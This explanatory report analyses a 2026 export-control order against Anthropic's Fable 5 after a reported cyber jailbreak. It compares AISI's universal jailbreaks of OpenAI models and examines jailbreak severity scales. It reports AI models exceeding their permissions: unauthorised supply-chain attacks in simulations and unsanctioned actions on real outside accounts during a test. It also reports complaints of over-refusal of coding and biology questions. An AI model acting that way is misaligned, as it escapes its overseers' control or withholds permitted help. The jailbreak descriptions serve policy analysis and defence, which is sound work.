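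A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic could perhaps have paused Fable for a few days while it and the government reviewed the evidence. A pause would have harmed Anthropic less than the order did, but Anthropic would also have conceded that a minor jailbreak was enough to take a product off sale.

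### Did the government ask Amazon for its view?

Politico quoted a source familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the government had asked for feedback on the new model. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the finding himself during a call about something else. An Amazon spokesperson said only that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". Both accounts could be true if officials asked for details after Jassy mentioned the problem.

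Amazon was an unusual source for the report. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold Fable 5 through its cloud service and had access to Mythos as a trusted partner, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. The report was therefore unlikely to be a purely commercial attack on Anthropic, but Amazon's stake doesn't make the technical finding more serious. It also isn't clear that Jassy wanted the model withdrawn, because he had told Bessent that his concern extended to every developer. Amazon took no visible part in the negotiations after the order.

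The government may also have moved quickly because officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to unnamed sources cited by Semafor. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. If the suspicion was well founded, it would justify much faster action than Amazon's finding alone would, but no official has publicly supported it.

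### Older quarrels

Amazon's report explains the timing of the order better than the reason for it. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had been poor for months. In February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Anthropic had wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It challenged the designation in court, and in early June, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth rejected its petition to change the designation, according to Fortune (2026).

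Sacks denied that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had anything to do with the export controls, but Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His reaction shows that he was hostile to Anthropic, but not that he influenced the decision.

The dispute over who had access to Mythos is more closely connected to the export controls. Anthropic had been giving an earlier version to trusted organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to The Washington Post, officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera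 and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* places the cutoff only days before the export controls.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the idea of export controls predated Amazon's report. Wired's sources said Amazon's finding added to existing concerns about SK Telecom, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

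The terms of the order support this reading. The order also cut off Mythos 5, which a worry about which foreign organisations had the model would more obviously justify than a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, since trusted partners were already using Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. The government also allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which suggests the same thing.

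A weaker explanation comes from an unnamed source, who suggested to Axios that Anthropic had inflamed matters by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", as Kahn recounts. She received the paper before the order, so her involvement could have annoyed officials in time to affect it, though her blog post came too late to do so. Still, the remark suggests that some officials cared about who had done the review as well as what it found.

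In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI has tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, Lutnick acted on 12 June either despite a favourable assessment of the safeguards or before CAISI had finished assessing them. Either way, Amazon's jailbreak does not seem enough to explain the order, though he may have had other reasons concerning Mythos.

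### The return and its price

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the weekend after the shutdown. Talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June, and two days later Politico reported that a deal was in preparation. The partial approval for Mythos 5 came on 26 June. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 tells the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Amazon's AI red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, helped improve the protections, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

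The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic gave no rate for variations on it. The company also admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints of tighter restrictions on coding and of blocked questions about basic biology. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe said that Fable 5, which had already balked at bland questions about pharmaceutical patents, seemed "even touchier than before". These are anecdotes, and the complaints about biology and patents may be unrelated to the cybersecurity classifier.

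Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Given the block rate, she seems to have been wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for the exact technique, but Anthropic's admission supports her prediction about defenders. The new classifier got Anthropic permission to sell Fable 5 again. If, as the company says, the technique had allowed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", the classifier also made the model less useful to programmers and hardly any safer.

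Anthropic also made promises to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will let government partners see its threat intelligence reports before publication, and take part in the federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities.
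- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies on a voluntary security standard.

It separately opened a channel for outside researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks and began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The promise about threat reports affects what the public learns about misuse. These reports describe how hackers and others have used Claude. Officials who see one early can warn victims or pursue suspects before the suspects know Anthropic has noticed them. They can also ask for changes. Anthropic did not give them a veto, but they have considerable leverage. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he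 set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. A company in that position may find it hard to refuse when an official asks it to leave something out, and readers of the published report would not know about the omission.

### Did secrecy let a disputed finding go unchecked?

People did check the claim that the government acted on, but most of the checking came too late or involved someone with a stake in the result. Critics of private reporting can still use the case to argue that nobody else could examine the claim. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but could not be certain because the government had not given it the evidence in writing. Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert to read the paper, and Anthropic had picked her. CAISI was better placed to be neutral, but it belongs to the department that issued the order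 and has not published its tests.

Secrecy also led to confusion about what Amazon had done. Gizmodo reported that Fable 5 had identified flaws in Amazon's own cybersecurity software, whereas Moussouris described tests on open-source code and deliberately planted errors. Even Lutnick's letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so for four days lawyers had to guess which law he had used.

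If Amazon had published its paper on Thursday, other researchers could have tried the same requests on GPT-5.5 or Kimi within hours, and officials deciding on Friday might have had several independent comparisons. Attackers would also have had the technique, but they would have gained very little if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same without any bypass. Publication would not have settled the dispute over SK Telecom or the NSA's wish for controls, and a government that already wanted to act might have treated a public jailbreak as even more urgent.

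The speed of the decision did at least as much harm as the secrecy. Officials could have kept the report private and still had it properly checked, by giving it to CAISI and two or three outside experts under a confidentiality agreement and asking them to run the same requests on other companies' models. That might have taken a few days. Instead, Lutnick's letter came roughly a day after Jassy's call with Bessent, and Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review.

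Amazon still does not appear to have published its report. Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud division, wrote about the redeployment but did not include the report. The new classifier now blocks the technique, so the usual reason for an embargo has largely gone, and Amazon could release the report without the prompts. Outsiders could then see which vulnerabilities Fable 5 had identified and how much work the researchers had done themselves, and judge whether Sacks's term "cyber weapon" was fair.

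## Why were OpenAI's models not withdrawn after jailbreaks were published?

In April 2026, two months before the Fable 5 order, OpenAI disclosed that British government testers had found a universal jailbreak of its new model, GPT-5.5. In July it disclosed that the same testers had found several more in the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to published accounts, these jailbreaks unblocked far more than Amazon's technique did, but the US government did not order either model withdrawn. The closest thing to an official explanation came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

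OpenAI had already agreed to hold GPT-5.6 back while officials assessed it, which is a better explanation for why that model wasn't withdrawn. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on general sale even though nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the jailbreak no longer worked.

### GPT-5.5 and the unverified fix

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, using malicious cybersecurity requests supplied by OpenAI. After six hours of expert work, its testers had a jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every request, including in long exchanges where the model carries out a task step by step. OpenAI reported this in the model's system card, which describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

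OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI launched the model anyway. It said in the card that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified, but it did not say this about AISI's.

AISI also published its own account. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT by the time The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported on that account. OpenAI's card did not describe the technique, so an attacker who read it learned only that experts could get past the safeguards in less than a working day.

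Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

GPT-5.5 was also good at hacking. It was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, though the simulated network had no active defenders. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5, found that it significantly helped novice and moderately skilled attackers.

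### What AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds and reported the jailbreaks it found to OpenAI, which changed its safeguards in response. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks "in all rounds thus far", often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. On public benchmarks, the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability.

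The testers had information that real attackers would lack. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A criminal who saw only refusals would probably need much longer to get past the safeguards than the hours the testers took.

Still, AISI's results show how much an automated search can miss. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one data-centre chip for about 80 years. Under the best attack from that search, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with its safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak in the model.

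OpenAI considers universal jailbreaks the main danger because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker has a trick that works nine times out of ten and needs it to work 50 times in a row, the chance of never being blocked is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200. An attacker can retry after a block, but each retry takes time and may draw attention to the account. A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty. Amazon's researchers, by contrast, needed several manual steps to turn Fable 5's answers into test scripts.

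OpenAI was more definite about some fixes than others. Four private testing organisations had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI said it had mitigated all their findings before launch. It wrote only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reported that OpenAI said it had addressed AISI's jailbreaks before the public release. That is slightly stronger than the card's wording, which does not establish that AISI confirmed the fixes.

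### The limited preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the export controls on Fable 5 were still in force. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, described these users as specifically approved by the White House. OpenAI's wording doesn't imply approval, since a company can share a list without asking anyone to approve it.

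Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* attributed the request to cybersecurity concerns similar to those behind the Fable order. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had first discussed with the government a framework in line with Trump's early June executive order on assessing national security risks.

OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July. AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the government had raised no objections. No export control directive against OpenAI became public. Commerce sends such directives privately, but one like Lutnick's would have been very hard to reconcile with a general release.

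The public therefore waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, not much less than the nearly three weeks that Fable 5 was unavailable. The main difference in how the government imposed these waits was that OpenAI delayed a product few people were using yet, while Anthropic had to withdraw one from its customers in an evening under threat of criminal penalties.

The safeguards chapter of the preview card covered OpenAI's automated attacks but had no section on AISI or the private testers. Those sections appeared on 9 July, the day of the general release. By the time the public read about AISI's jailbreaks, officials had already had two weeks to object to the release. It isn't public whether they had seen AISI's results, but the published finding could hardly have shocked them as Amazon's report did.

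### How the cases compare

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon | AISI | AISI |
| First known recipient | Anthropic, then US officials | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Stage | After launch | Before launch | Before general release |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit | Every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's set | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
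| Evidence of uplift | Weaker models managed the same tasks, according to Anthropic | Irregular found significant uplift for less skilled attackers | AISI judged the model able to attack small, weakly defended networks |
| State of the fix | None when the order came | Updated, but AISI could not verify it | OpenAI worked on the reported jailbreaks; AISI expected more |
| US response | Export controls | No public action | Request for a limited preview |

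The uplift evidence for OpenAI's models comes from tests of their capabilities, rather than from attacks by people using a jailbreak. AISI's judgement about GPT-5.6 also assumes that the attacker is already inside the network. Even so, the severity of the jailbreaks cannot explain the responses, because officials would have worried more about GPT-5.5 than Fable 5 if they had ranked the findings by breadth and uplift.

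### Did the reporting channel make the difference?

Supporters of coordinated disclosure could argue that AISI's approach keeps governments calm. Its testers gave OpenAI time to respond, and the public learned of each finding along with OpenAI's account of its response. Nobody had to call the Treasury secretary or judge an unfamiliar technical claim overnight.

But Amazon also told Anthropic before it told the government. If a calm response depended on a finished repair, GPT-5.5 should have caused trouble, because AISI had been unable to verify one. A working relationship with a British institute also reassures American officials only indirectly. AISI's channel clearly did give OpenAI time that Anthropic didn't have.

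Prior review by American officials is a more convincing explanation of why GPT-5.6 was not withdrawn. The officials had seen its capabilities before the preview and had nearly two weeks to raise objections. CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 before launch. Its experts observed only a marginal improvement in hacking ability over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, although GPT-5.5 did better on set challenges. An official who relied on that assessment would have had little reason to treat a jailbreak as an emergency.

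Anthropic had also told the government about its launch in advance, so contact alone was evidently not enough to prevent a withdrawal. OpenAI also had the advantage of going second. It had seen the government shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier, so it knew what might follow if it refused a request to delay. The preview was legally voluntary, but the earlier shutdown made it much harder to refuse.

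### Did the government treat Anthropic differently?

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that a developer's relationship with the US government affected how the government responded to jailbreaks. OpenAI sold this leading American model with a publicly acknowledged universal jailbreak and no outside confirmation of a fix, and the government took no visible action. A narrower finding about a company already in dispute with the Pentagon led to export controls in about a day.

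The unnamed official's remark about the bar set by Mythos suggests a less political reason, but test results support it only weakly. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos Preview 74.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was newer than Mythos Preview, so the official may have been right about Mythos 5. The government has not published a comparison that would settle this.

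Hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation either, because the government also held back OpenAI's next model. Officials had separate worries about which foreign companies Anthropic had allowed to use Mythos, and no comparable dispute about OpenAI is publicly known. Officials who read about GPT-5.5's jailbreak in April also had no new policy to apply, because Trump did not sign his order on testing frontier models until June. No chief executive is known to have phoned officials to complain about that jailbreak.

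The GPT-5.5 case disproves the rule that a universal jailbreak in a leading model will cause the US government to withdraw it. It does not show that publication protected OpenAI, because the developer, the finder, the reporting channel and the stage of release all differed from the Fable case. Two other kinds of case would help separate these factors. In one, AISI would find a universal jailbreak in an Anthropic model before launch, and Anthropic would publish it. In the other, a competitor would privately warn the White House about an OpenAI model already on sale. If the government imposed controls only in the second case, the reporting channel would look much more important than the developer.

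### Who controls the story in a system card?

The public might never have learned that AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in every round if OpenAI's card had not reported it. AISI's blog lists no separate post about those jailbreaks. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an outside tester's expectation that more jailbreaks would follow, which few companies would put in a product announcement.

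OpenAI nevertheless decided when and where readers would see it. The card opens with the six most important points about the models. One describes the safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release and cites the 700,000 GPU-hours. None mentions AISI's jailbreaks, which appear much further down, in a subsection on outside testing. OpenAI also gives exact success rates, before and after the fix, for the attack it found itself, but none for AISI's. It doesn't disclose how many rounds there were, how many requests each jailbreak unblocked or whether AISI retested the final version.

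Some of this omission is reasonable, since OpenAI says it left out details that might help attackers and kept them in an internal report. But the number of rounds and the retest results would help attackers very little, and outsiders need both to judge whether the safeguards were improving.

Readers can also misunderstand a card that covers many tests. After describing AISI's jailbreaks, the news site Forkast wrote that this was "not theoretical", citing Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover previously unknown vulnerabilities. Irregular had measured what the model could do, which doesn't show that an ordinary user could get the same help past the safeguards.

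OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 recorded one success in ten attempts at AISI's network simulation, while AISI's own post, as reported by The Decoder, gave two. OpenAI used AISI's figure in its July card. The difference is small and may simply reflect later runs, but readers could notice it only because AISI had published separately. Readers could check claims about safeguards in a similar way if the tester published a short statement giving the hours spent, the access provided and the result of any retest. Whether a tester may publish one can depend on its contract with the developer.

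### Findings on later OpenAI models

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for some users in August and kept the same safeguards. In September it released a successor, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to describe the models' trained refusals without the classifiers that normally back them up. The results are encouraging for Astra, but by publishing them OpenAI also disclosed how often GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals had failed under attack, two months after that model's launch.

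On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that the target relies on. The finding concerns misbehaviour by the model itself rather than a user bypassing its safeguards. AISI's blog lists no further post on jailbreaks of OpenAI models up to late October, while OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows that the company was still publishing updates to its system cards at that time.

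AISI may also have fewer chances to find jailbreaks. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports on 25 September that neither company would let AISI test its new models, and noted that Anthropic had already declined once within the past month. In late July, an OpenAI model took unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during an AISI hacking test. OpenAI wrote that AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, and thanked the institute for its partnership. The incident may have made developers more cautious, though the reported refusals could have other causes. If AISI loses early access, outsiders may not find the next universal jailbreak until the model is on sale, when, as Anthropic discovered, there is much less time to assess its significance.

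## How is a jailbreak's severity scored, and how does publication change the score?

When officials restricted Fable 5, they had no agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's jailbreak was or compare it with the ones AISI had found in OpenAI's models. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it hoped would let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. One of its four axes measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, so publishing a hard-to-find jailbreak raises its score.

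### The four axes

Two axes describe what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and two describe how soon it could become a practical problem.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do as much | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
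| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

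Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain, also called uplift, when a jailbroken model gives many answers and only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with AI models a jailbreak requires, not how much hacking skill. A jailbreak that produces an expert-level exploit after a week of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Anthropic scores ease assuming the attacker already knows the technique, so publication should change only the discoverability score.

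### From four scores to one level

The scorer adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: None or Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Similarly, a jailbreak's total could rise by the same number of points if it worked on many more targets or if many more attackers could obtain it.

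If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that worked everywhere but added no new capability could score full marks on the other three axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database, rates CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

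Publication cannot raise the score of a jailbreak that offers no capability gain. If Anthropic is right that many weaker models could do the same work, Amazon's technique probably offers no such gain, and it would have rated CJS-0 whether Amazon told the Treasury secretary about it or posted it online.

The scorer may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced an output that is dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no way to fix the problem soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another that is not yet fixed.

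### Scoring one jailbreak twice

Suppose the water engineer's finding is scored this way. Anthropic's maximum score for capability gain is 4. This example assumes that the other three axes also run from 0 to 4, and that totals of 1 to 4 give CJS-1, 5 to 8 CJS-2, 9 to 12 CJS-3, and 13 to 16 CJS-4. These cut-offs are made up for the example.

The model's answers go somewhat beyond the pump manuals, but an attacker would still have to correct them, so capability gain is 2. The technique unblocks several kinds of task, all involving pumps, so breadth is also 2. It usually works within a couple of tries, so ease is 3.

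| | Confidential report to Alder | Public post with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |
| Level | CJS-2 (Medium) | CJS-3 (High) |

The post raises the jailbreak by one level, although the model still gives the same answers. With these cut-offs, going from 0 to 4 on discoverability always adds one level, because each level is four points wide. If discoverability were worth at most 2 points, the effect of publication would depend on how close the jailbreak already was to the next level. This jailbreak would still reach CJS-3, rising from 7 to 9, but one that started at 5 would reach only 7 and stay at CJS-2.

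The engineer could also publish a general description and withhold the prompt. If that scored 2 for discoverability, the total would be 9 and the level would again be CJS-3. An official who saw only the level could not tell whether her post included a prompt that attackers could copy into a chatbot.

The confidential score is also uncertain because her jailbreak could fit two conflicting rules in Anthropic's draft. The draft gives full marks to a jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. She found the technique in her spare time, so others could probably find it too. If ease of finding takes priority, the confidential report also scores 4, and publication doesn't change the score.

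To decide how much a finder's silence should lower a jailbreak's score, a scorer could estimate what it would cost someone else to find the jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* estimates this cost for four models. Silence about a jailbreak that costs $58 to find, like the one of Grok 4.5, shouldn't lower the score by much. Silence about one that the same search failed to find after spending more than $14,000 should lower it much more.

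### How Log4Shell fell to zero

A jailbreak's score can also fall while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which many programs use to record events. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers, and it became public in December 2021.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell at a time when it assumes no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the severity level falls to CJS-0.

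The example shows that publication can raise or lower the score. Publishing a jailbreak makes the technique easier to obtain, which raises discoverability. Publishing a vulnerability the model found lets others add it to their scanners, which eventually removes the capability gain. The engineer could raise the score by posting her prompt, and a pump manufacturer might lower it by publishing and repairing the weaknesses her answers relied on.

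The score would also fall if a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though nobody would be safer. The lower score would be accurate in one sense, because breaking into the first model would no longer give attackers anything extra. But if the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company might count the other four as existing tools and score its own capability gain at zero. To prevent this, scorers would have to exclude from existing tools anything that attackers can get from another model only by using the same jailbreak.

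### Why publication counts only as a danger

Anthropic doesn't lower the score on any axis for the fixes or outside scrutiny that publication may bring, or raise it when a developer ignores a report. If Alder did nothing about the engineer's report for six months, the jailbreak would stay at CJS-2. If the engineer then published it to force a response, the jailbreak would rise to CJS-3, and anyone looking only at the score would conclude that she had made things worse.

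This could affect what developers tell officials. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when it finds a significant jailbreak. If Anthropic and the government defined "significant" as CJS-3 or above, and the same rule applied to Alder, Alder would have to report the engineer's jailbreak only after it became public, when officials could already read about it online.

People who find jailbreaks have the opposite incentive. A developer that uses the scale to decide what to fix first will prioritize a public jailbreak over an otherwise identical confidential one, so someone who wants a quick fix has a reason to publish, or at least to threaten to.

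The best defence of Anthropic's choice is that a severity score should describe the danger at the time of scoring. A working jailbreak is more dangerous when anyone can copy it, even if the finder had good reasons for publishing. If publication leads to a fix, a later score will reflect the benefit. Once the fix is complete, the technique no longer unblocks anything, so its capability gain is zero and publishing it at that point, as in coordinated disclosure, does not raise the score. Subtracting points for publication could also lead a developer to treat a jailbreak as less urgent because attackers had it.

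In the same document, Anthropic endorses the security community's view that responsible public disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

This defence works if engineers use the scale to decide what to fix today, but not if the score is used to judge whether someone should have published, because that depends on how long the jailbreak would otherwise have lasted. If one CJS level means three times the danger, publication reduces total harm only if it cuts the jailbreak's remaining life to less than a third. Arora and his co-authors' estimate for software vendors implied a cut to about 42%, which would not be enough. It would be enough if a level meant only twice the danger. Nobody has measured the danger per level or the cut in remaining life for jailbreaks, so developers would do better to report the level with and without discoverability, and how many days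 the finding has been open.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework and was taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware called the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, helped write it.

The Forum kept all four axes under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. It also kept the moving baseline. Its example is a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. An attacker can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain unless it produces a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum adds that developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

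The top scores are more concrete than Anthropic's description of its axes. For capability gain, a 3 means the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. For scope, it means the technique works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For deployment, it means a novice can produce an automated attack with little effort.

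The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood, then adds the two for a final rating. Publishing a jailbreak raises its likelihood score but doesn't change its severity score.

AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high for severity. But they might score low for discovery, because AISI's testers had inside information and the Forum gives its lowest discovery score to techniques that require elevated access, a lot of money or specialist infrastructure.

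According to Tom's Hardware, that lowest score depends on how hard the technique is to find, not on whether the finder has kept it private. If so, the Forum has removed the conflict in Anthropic's draft. A jailbreak that is easy to find would still score high for discovery after a private report, and publishing it would change the rating very little.

The Forum also uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. Without a ceiling, a jailbreak that scored only 1 for capability gain could reach 13 points and CJS-4 under the worked example's cut-offs by being broad, easy and public. A ceiling should prevent publicity from turning a minor jailbreak into a critical one.

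Neither organisation limits scoring to an independent body. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a common method for developers and security researchers. The engineer and Alder could score the same jailbreak and compare results, but the Forum belongs to the developers, and Alder does not have to accept her score.

### The comparison with CVSS

Both drafts borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Worked Examples*, part of an online guide to CVSS, lists Log4Shell's score as 10.0. That score describes what the flaw lets an attacker do to a vulnerable computer. It doesn't fall to zero when scanners learn to find the flaw, because an unpatched computer is as exposed as before. A CJS score can fall to zero in that situation because it describes what the model adds.

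CVSS also keeps the effect of publicity separate from the score for the flaw itself, while Anthropic's draft combines the two in one total. CVSS has a base score for the flaw, a threat layer for whether attackers have a way to exploit it, and an environmental layer for the organisation's own circumstances. The guide's *Quick Reference Cheatsheet* explains that the threat layer removes false urgency from the 95% of catalogued flaws with no known exploit. Public attack code therefore affects urgency in CVSS too, but a reader can still look up the base score on its own.

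Many organisations looked only at the CVSS base score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research suggesting that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision framework. Officials could misuse a CJS level in the same way, particularly if they have only a few hours to decide whether a model should stay on sale.

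A jailbreak's severity also depends on where the model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that one technique can be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and an emergency in a model that controls a company's live systems. Neither draft has an axis for this. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. A developer can reply that it has to rate a jailbreak before anyone has used it, and that it often can't see what its customers have connected to the model. Each customer would have to adjust the score for its own setting, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

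### Who decides what counts as a gain?

Capability gain is the most important axis and the hardest to score. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of a baseline an open question. A scorer must decide which tools count as already available, whether to include models that are cheap but unreliable, and whether to measure the gain for experts or for beginners. Anthropic reserves its top score for jailbreaks that match experts' abilities or greatly speed up their work. That is sensible for the most sophisticated attacks, but a jailbreak that made thousands of beginners moderately competent could do more damage in total.

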